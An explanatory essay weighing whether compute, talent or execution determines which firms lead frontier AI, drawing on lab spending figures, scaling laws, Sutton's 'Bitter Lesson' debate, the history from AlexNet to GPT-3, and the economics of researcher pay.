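# Compute or talent: which input decides who leads frontier AI

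## What does it mean to say that compute or talent limits AI progress?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few firms train them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI) have also spent heavily, and several Chinese developers are some way behind. Observers disagree about why the leading firms lead. Some credit compute, meaning computing capacity, and the capital that pays for it, some credit a small number of very able researchers, and some credit good management. The answer matters to governments because they can count and license chips far more easily than they can control what researchers know.

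### The inputs and the two stages of training

A developer needs compute, talent and data, and uses capital to pay for all three. Compute covers the chips, the data centres that hold them and the time they run. Talent means the researchers and engineers who develop the models. Data includes the text, code and other material that a model learns from, and the tasks it practises on.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being a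 helpful and honest assistant among the things that RL teaches. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. Two developers could therefore reach the same loss and still release models of quite different ability.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For pretraining, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

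training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a realistic size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's figures, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as much. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including RL, according to company statements relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

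It is also a small job for a leading lab. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 17 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Experiments take the largest part of AI labs' compute spending, Epoch AI finds, and serving customers takes much of the rest. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). So "compute" can mean the training compute of one model or a developer's whole supply. The first can be small when the second is large, because a developer may run many experiments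 to learn how to train a model with little compute.

### What makes an input binding

The binding input is the one for which a small increase, with the others held fixed, would raise a developer's progress most. A lab needs both chips and researchers to produce anything, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more overall.

A formula helps here. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

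(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and they need compute to run the tests. According to Tadepalli, each input limits how useful the other can be.

Suppose a lab that spends $800 million a year on research compute and $200 million on researchers gets another $100 million. Spending it on compute would give the lab 12.5 per cent more compute and, by the formula, about 5 per cent more progress. Spending it on researchers of the same quality at the same pay would give the lab 50 per cent more researchers and about 25 per cent more progress. Researchers are therefore the binding input for this lab, even though compute takes four-fifths of its budget.

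The result depends on the formula, which assumes that each input can partly substitute for the other. Suppose instead that every dollar of research staff needs exactly five dollars of compute to test its ideas. The $200 million of staff could then use $1 billion of compute, but the lab has only $800 million. Hiring more researchers would only add to the backlog of untested ideas, while $100 million of extra compute would raise progress by an eighth. Compute is now the binding input, even though the lab's spending is the same as before. Empirical estimates disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth.

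Real accounts leave the same room for doubt. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, in millions of dollars:

| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (staff and other together) | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 |

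The spending figures for the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) come from their listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports and are rougher. Research compute is the largest single expense at all three labs, which is compatible with either compute or talent being the input that limits progress.

A lab that could move money freely between compute and talent would do so until an extra dollar spent on either helped equally. At that point, neither input would limit progress more than the other. If one stays scarce for long, the likely reason is that money cannot readily buy more of it.

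### Why money is not the same as compute

Anthropic's position in the autumn of 2026 shows the difference. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its compute spending had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Its cash would have covered spending at that rate for about three years, so a shortage of cash probably did not limit its compute that quarter. Capital could well become the limit over a longer period, because Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

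Part of the delay is physical. *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour* (Stan, 2026) reports waits of ten years or more for a grid connection in Europe's congested markets, and of up to 42 weeks for equipment. Denmark's grid operator stopped accepting new connections in March 2026, when the queue held about 60 gigawatts of projects and national peak demand was about 7 gigawatts. Industry executives disagree about what is scarce. The head of the chip designer Broadcom said that capital might be the biggest constraint, and a day later Abhijit Dubey, who runs the data centre operator NTT Data, said that it is not an issue.

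Chips are rationed too. American export controls hold back Chinese developers whatever their budgets, and China's own chip industry cannot yet fill the gap. Buyers free of government restrictions also ran short in 2026. The largest cloud companies were on track for nearly $700 billion in capital spending that year, but the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that frontier labs said they feared they had spent too little or had failed to secure the energy, chips or leases they needed.

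A lab with money can get more compute quickly when another company has some to spare. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and the price may include a large premium.

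People are even harder to buy. Some researchers refuse very high offers because they prefer their current colleagues or project, or because they expect their existing shares to be worth more. According to Epoch AI, when Mark Zuckerberg recruited for Meta's new AI lab in 2025, he offered enormous pay packages and promised "industry-leading levels of compute." Because good researchers want chips to work with, the labs with the most compute probably also have the best talent, which makes it hard to tell which of the two produced a lab's success.

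### Three questions that the debate confuses

"Compute limits AI progress" may be a claim about what moves the frontier over time. Compute is an obvious candidate because the industry's total supply has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. OpenAI's own supply grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But methods also improved over those years, so the growth in compute alone does not show how much of the progress came from compute.

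It is a different matter to ask what explains the gap between rivals at one date. An input can explain a difference only to the extent that the rivals differ in it. If every leading lab had the same compute, compute would explain nothing about their order, however much it had done for all of them. The actual supplies are unequal, though none is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

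| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. But a lab can have more compute than a rival and still have a weaker product. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model does programming work by itself. This is weak evidence against compute as an explanation, because it covers one skill at one moment and the ranges in the table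 overlap.

Such comparisons are also inaccurate when they count all of a parent company's chips as the lab's. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with uses such as recommendation systems.

Compute could decide which firms get into the leading group without deciding their order within it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A gap of that size affects how many experiments a lab can run, how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. Similarly, height keeps most people out of professional basketball but is a poor guide to which professionals are best. It may therefore be true both that compute keeps newcomers out and that talent separates OpenAI from Anthropic.

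### Three views

The compute view holds that no realistic advantage in skill makes up for a large disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI states it most directly, calling compute "the biggest factor for which companies can compete at the capabilities frontier." It accepts that labs with little compute can use it more efficiently, above all by training on the outputs of stronger models, but concludes that this probably narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. It calls the evidence "pretty limited." The claim is about who can compete, and it could be true even if compute were a poor predictor of how the leaders rank. OpenAI goes further in its own case, presenting its compute lead over Anthropic to investors as an advantage, Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. An older and more general form of the view goes back to the computer scientist Richard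 Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

On the talent view, several firms can obtain enough compute, and the few people who know what to do with it make the difference between them. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025), from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says that "with compute more abundant, talent is the new bottleneck in AI," and points to pay packages like those of professional athletes. High pay for a handful of people suggests that employers see very large differences between researchers. But the premise that compute is more abundant is weak given the shortages of 2026. The talent view does not depend on that premise, since a shortage that affects all the leaders similarly still leaves room for talent to decide between them. *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, takes a milder view and treats both massive compute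 and skill in using it as requirements.

According to the execution view, labs with similar chips and similar people will still get different results, because some set priorities, divide up compute and coordinate their teams better than others. This view has fewer outright advocates, and the closest is the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel. His *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025) describes frontier models as the work of semi-isolated teams, which separately handle architecture, pretraining data, later training and engineering. Each team tends to think its own part is the most important. Raffel thinks this division is "likely limiting progress" because many promising questions fall between the teams, such as how to filter pretraining data to suit the abilities that later training will try to bring out. He does not claim that organisation decides which lab leads. Connor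 Teskey of Brookfield Asset Management makes a similar point about the supply of compute, telling a panel reported by Stan that the bottleneck is who can get data centre projects built.

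## Does the bitter lesson imply that the firm with the most compute wins?

People who expect compute to decide the AI race often cite Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin." Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, was writing for other researchers about which methods deserve their time, and the essay does not discuss firms.

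The explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. With fixed computation, building in human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve results. But over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project," far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

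Sutton gives four cases. In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to a program that searched huge numbers of positions on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Deep learning later took speech recognition further in that direction. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to detect edges and simple solid shapes, but modern neural networks learn which features to detect. Their designers build in little more than convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in an image.

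Sutton says that in each case, human knowledge helped at first and then progress levelled off. The breakthrough came from search or learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as they get more computation.

### How much does more compute help?

Sutton offered history but no measurements. Ten months later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided some. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. For compute spent in the best way, the curve was

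L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The design of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

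A curve of this form eventually reaches zero, which real text does not allow, because nobody can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten at some point. The more general form, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore has a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who treated parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and re-estimated it as

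L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Ten times the compute allows 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens, which lowers the loss to 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493, or about 1.921. This reduces the total loss by less than 3 per cent, but the part above the 1.8172 floor by about a third.

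It is hard to say what such a fall is worth, because loss does not directly measure what a model can do for a user. The formula also becomes less reliable at large scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap widened. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that RL had no public scaling law in early 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same pattern in RL as in pretraining. He said that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

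### From methods to firms

Some investors have drawn economic conclusions from the essay. Casado (2025), in *Bitter Economics*, argues that AI developers now build systems that "turn large amounts of capital into working solutions," and that this goes a long way towards explaining how fast AI companies grow and raise money. That is still a claim about the industry as a whole. To conclude that the firm with the most compute will win, one needs something like the following argument:

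1. In the long run, general methods that use growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. The rival firms all use such methods, and use them about equally well.
3. With such methods, more compute gives a better model.
4. A firm with less compute cannot buy more before the race is over.
5. The lesson works fast enough to decide that race.

Scaling laws are good evidence that more compute gives a better model, at least as measured by loss. They also imply that a small lead in compute improves the model only slightly. OpenAI had roughly one and a half times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If each company had used all its compute for a single training run of the same design, scaling laws predict that the part of the loss that more compute can reduce would have been about 7 per cent lower for OpenAI than for Anthropic. With a tenfold lead, it would have been a third lower.

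### Do general methods win in the long run?

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that the successes Sutton credits to computation depended on human ingenuity that had merely moved elsewhere. People designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also chose the network's architecture and labelled the images it learned from. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

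Part of the dispute is about terminology, since Sutton accepts convolution and objects only to building in more specific knowledge. But Brooks's point matters for firms, because if general methods still need ingenuity to work, a firm has to employ the people who have it.

Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford the necessary computation, and that slowing progress in chips would make this worse. AI compute has kept growing despite the slowdown, but much of that growth came from companies spending more. Sutton describes computation getting cheaper for everyone, which favours no firm, whereas growth that comes from spending favours firms that can raise the money. Brooks's objection about cost therefore supports the claim that compute keeps small developers out.

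Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson. They use massive computation, he told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge," because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another knowledge-based method that lost. He also described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

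Sutton has since acted on this view by founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. The lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. That goal suggests he does not think the largest data centre must win.

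Amodei is less worried. He finds it puzzling that models need far more text than any person reads, but guesses that it does not matter. He thinks pretraining gives models some of what evolution gave humans, and that a trained model then adapts quickly to new material it is given. Events so far support Amodei, since no system of the kind Sutton describes had displaced language models by late 2026. Even Brooks, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), credits neural networks and RL with "tremendous success after success." He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for about 200 years before engineers turned to other technologies for new problems. He does not predict when engineers will move on from current methods.

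If Sutton is right about language models and a new method replaces them, the firm with the most compute could still stay ahead if it learned the method quickly, because it could run the method at the largest scale. Sutton's doubts weaken the view that compute decides who leads mainly if the discoverers can keep their method secret for a while.

### Do the rivals differ only in compute?

All the leading labs pretrain transformers, a type of neural network, and then apply reinforcement learning. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who accepts the lesson, calls the whole AI industry "bitter-lesson-pilled" in *Human-Pilled* (2026).

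The firms can still differ in how well they use the shared methods. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. Compute alone could determine how the firms rank only under the hard reading, but Sutton's cases support only the soft one. Rogers suggests that language models work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. If so, firms can also differ in how much human data they have.

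Amodei's version of the lesson allows for such differences. In a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis," which he describes as basically the same idea as Sutton's, he argued that clever techniques matter very little and listed about seven things that do. The list starts with raw compute, followed by the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items about numerical stability. A firm can buy compute directly, but good data and stable training runs depend heavily on its staff.

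Chinchilla shows how much the division of compute between model size and data can matter. Google's DeepMind trained it with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Other developers had made the same mistake DeepMind made with Gopher, enlarging their models without adding data, and Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on size. By the re-estimated formula, a run balanced like Chinchilla's would have matched Gopher's loss with a little over half the compute. The better division was therefore equivalent to nearly doubling compute, which is more than OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

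The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues also contained an error. One of their three methods implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the other two implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Because DeepMind had published its results, outsiders could find the error and rivals could copy the training recipe. A lab that keeps a discovery this important secret can hold its advantage for longer.

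People also had to find the general methods. Programmers devised the search procedures that won at chess, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and others worked out how to apply RL to language models. Sutton partly acknowledges this when he writes that, once computation was plentiful, "a means was found to put it to good use." In 2025 he went further and credited researchers with any ability current systems have to generalise well, arguing that nothing in the training algorithm produces it.

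Somebody also has to decide that a method is worth scaling before there is proof. Amodei recalls giving the scaling results about a 50 per cent chance of leading where he hoped when he first saw them in 2019. OpenAI later trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model behind the published scaling curve. The compute was useful to OpenAI because a few people had correctly judged how to use it.

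### Can a firm buy compute later?

Sutton's reasoning suggests that a firm with less compute can catch up later, since cheaper computation "inevitably becomes available." The shortages of 2026 made that harder, but ordering early carries a serious risk. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic, which is why the company commits to compute more cautiously than the largest cloud firms. A cautious buyer can still add capacity later. Anthropic made up some of the difference by renting xAI's Colossus 1 data centre at a high price.

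The industry's total supply of compute is doubling every seven months. If two developers both grow at that pace, the one with half as much compute is about seven months behind. That lag could be decisive if AI systems soon take over AI research and the first firm to automate it pulls away. In an ordinary product market, where rivals release new models several times a year, the follower can survive and perhaps overtake the leader.

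### Does the lesson work fast enough?

Sutton's examples took decades to play out. The lesson may take effect faster now, because the industry's compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in about two years. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, tenfold growth took nearly seven years. But a lead at the frontier usually lasts less than two years.

Over shorter periods the lesson favours building in human knowledge, which Sutton says "always helps in the short term." RL environments may be a current example. Patel observed to Amodei that companies now build them to teach models particular skills, such as using Slack. Amodei answered that Anthropic does not aim to cover every skill. It wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as happened when OpenAI moved from the narrow text behind GPT-1 to the broad web text behind GPT-2. If Patel's suspicion is right, general methods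 will eventually make the hand-built tasks obsolete, but a firm that builds good ones could still have the better product this year.

The essay therefore gives a firm good reason to worry about relying on hand-built knowledge for too long, and about having far less compute than its rivals when a general method starts to work. It supports the view that a tenfold shortage of compute is very hard to overcome. It does not show how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will rank, since all three have a great deal of compute and took Sutton's advice years ago. Their order could depend on who finds the next improvement in method and how long the others take to copy it, and Sutton's history of the field offers little evidence about either.

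## How did the weight of compute and researchers shift from 2012 to 2026?

Deep learning's breakthrough came from hardware that a student could afford. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards meant for video games. Its top five guesses missed the correct label on 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

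The three already saw compute as a constraint. They wrote in their paper that the size of their network was limited by the memory on their graphics cards and by how long they were willing to train it, and that faster cards and more data would improve the results. Compute limited what anyone could achieve that year, but their rivals could have bought the same cards, so skill had more to do with who won. Krizhevsky, for example, had written unusually fast code for running such networks on graphics cards.

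### Compute grew much faster than teams until 2020

Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. Eight researchers at Google removed this wait with the transformer, which they introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It lets every word draw directly on every other word, and training handles all the positions in a sentence at once. Graphics chips are good at this kind of parallel work, so much larger training runs became practical.

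The transformer, introduced in 2017, needed only a small training run. Its inventors trained the larger of their two models in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, and estimated the total at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly fifty times what AlexNet took. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from the same year that learned Go by playing against itself, took several thousand times as much compute as the transformer. The method behind all of today's leading models therefore came from a team that used no more compute than many other groups could have matched.

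In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported in a post called *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. It rose more than 300,000 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have given only about a sixfold rise. Most of the growth came from developers spending more to use more chips and run them for longer.

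Training compute did not keep growing at that pace. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier, whereas the old trend would have produced an increase of about 500 times. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models later grew four to five times a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

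GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. AlexNet's team had three people and GPT-3's had 25, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Author lists are a rough measure of labour, but no plausible correction would bring the growth in team size close to the growth in compute.

GPT-3 was also a bet. OpenAI kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and made the model more than a hundred times larger. Scaling laws predicted that the pretraining loss would fall, but not whether the model would be more useful. At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's researchers tested whether a model could instead learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. They trained models of eight sizes and found that the larger ones did this much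 better.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-3's whole development cost about $4 million. Several companies could have paid that, but few had people who believed in scaling up language models strongly enough to try it. Once OpenAI had published the result, rivals no longer needed people with that conviction, and a team at Meta set out to reproduce the model as OPT-175B. GPT-3's success made compute matter more because other companies now knew what to spend money on.

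### What researchers said limited them

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. More researchers named talent than compute on each of three questions: what had contributed to their projects' success, what they would prioritize with more funding, and what limited their choice of projects. They also cited lack of data more often than lack of compute as a reason for rejecting projects.

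Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 500 American responses to the survey. University and company researchers differed little. Academics spent less on compute but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and were more likely to say their needs were growing faster than their access.

These answers are good evidence about AI research in general but weak evidence about frontier labs. If many of the company researchers had been training the largest models, their answers would probably have differed much more from those of academics. The survey found that people who used more compute worried more about not having enough and were more likely to make it a top priority for extra money. Frontier labs use far more than almost anyone else. Musser, the survey's lead author, urged AI commentators to make policy proposals that suit the whole field and not only "a few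 important but anomalous language models," but the question of who leads at the frontier is about those models.

Researchers choose projects that suit their resources, so someone with eight chips never considers training a rival to GPT-3. If asked what holds their work back, they may well name a missing colleague, even though a thousand times more compute would let them do completely different work.

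CSET collected the answers to its *Compute Survey 2022* in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When it presented the findings in May 2023, it said growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. But OpenAI's supply of compute then grew seventeenfold in two years, and by 2026 frontier labs still feared they had too little.

### How developers divided their money

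Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that experiments and failed attempts brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. For staff costs, they took the list of contributors to each model and estimated what share of their time each person gave and what they earned.

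Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Excluding equity, the staff share falls to between about a fifth and a third. Gemini's 49 per cent is probably too high, since Google makes its own chips cheaply and listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little work on the model.

The staff share changed little between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, even though the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development from $4 million to $90 million. Teams grew more slowly than hardware costs, so the hardware cost per contributor roughly doubled, from about $160,000 to $320,000.

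These estimates understate how much capital a developer needed because they count only the value the chips lost while being used for each model. For GPT-4's final training run, that loss plus energy came to $40 million, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A startup could have paid the researchers on such a project and still been unable to get the hardware.

Company accounts extend the comparison to 2026, though they cover more than model development. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its staff costs rose almost sixfold to $3.2 billion over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Staff costs therefore rose from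 about 19 to 26 per cent of the combined total.

Stock awards made up $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase in staff costs, and their recorded cost depends on how highly the company values its shares, so the apparent move towards people may partly reflect that valuation. The staff total also includes people who do no research, and the compute bill includes chips that serve customers. Less than a third of the compute went to customers, and leaving it out would raise the staff share to at most about 35 per cent, within the range that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models.

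Much smaller labs divide their spending similarly. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 accounts, staff costs made up about 21 per cent of combined staff and compute costs at MiniMax and 27 per cent at Z.ai. The split is evidently a poor guide to which labs lead.

OpenAI's compute figures are clearer than its staff figures. According to Epoch AI, the company reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has recently been tripling each year, while Anthropic's has been quadrupling.

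### Why pay rose along with compute budgets

Pay offers to leading researchers rose sharply in 2025, most famously when Meta was recruiting for its new AI lab. This suggests that compute had not simply become more important than people. Each researcher was probably directing more compute, which made good decisions about how to use it more valuable.

Suppose a lab gives the head of a research team $10 million of compute a year. Under an ordinary team leader, 60 per cent of it goes on experiments that help to improve the next model. Under a better one, 70 per cent does. The gain from hiring the better leader is

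(0.70 − 0.60) × $10 million = $1 million a year

If the team's compute grows to $100 million and the two candidates are as good as before, the gain becomes $10 million a year. The lab can then afford a premium ten times as large for the same difference in skill.

How much of this the researcher gets depends on rival employers. If the other labs have only $10 million per team, they will not pay a premium of more than $1 million, and the rich lab needs to offer only slightly more. Once a second lab has $100 million per team, the two can bid the premium up towards $10 million. Pay can therefore jump even when compute grows smoothly. This fits 2025, when several labs had large supplies of compute and Meta was willing to outbid the others.

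The example probably exaggerates the effect, because a team with ten times the compute will run some experiments it previously thought not worth running. The formula Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt accounts for this. It gives compute an exponent of 0.45, so an additional researcher at a lab with ten times the compute and the same staff still adds 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as much progress as before.

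The argument for paying researchers more depends on compute per researcher. If a lab had ten times the compute and ten times as many equally good researchers, each would direct as much compute as before, and the argument would give no reason to pay them more. In practice, compute has grown faster than staff. Anthropic's staff rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year, while its compute spending grew about fourfold a year, so compute spending per employee rose by roughly half each year.

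An average also doesn't show that a few people in each lab choose the size of the next model, the data it learns from and the methods used in the main run. At Anthropic's spending rate of nearly $40 billion a year, a choice that saved one per cent of the compute would save close to $400 million a year. A very large pay offer can therefore make sense for someone who makes such choices well.

This argument holds only if the lab can recognise better judgement before hiring and the judgement is hard to copy. A lab that can learn a good method from a published paper does not need to hire its inventor. Some of the 2025 offers may also have paid for knowledge of a rival's methods. Either way, high pay does not show that talent matters instead of compute. On this argument, researchers are expensive partly because compute is plentiful, and a lab with few chips would have much less reason to match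 the offers.

### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's costs shifted back towards compute in the third quarter of 2026. Staff cost $1.7 billion, only slightly more than the quarterly average for the first half of the year, while compute spending more than doubled from its first-half average to nearly $10 billion. Staff's share of the combined total fell from 26 to about 15 per cent.

Part of this swing came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's bill. The shortage went beyond Anthropic, since the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, according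 to Epoch AI. Historically, chips had become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year.

Anthropic had also committed to $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Over the two decades that Rijo gives for these commitments, this averages about $45 billion a year, more than six times the annual staff bill at the third-quarter rate. No lab can reserve researchers that far ahead. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year.

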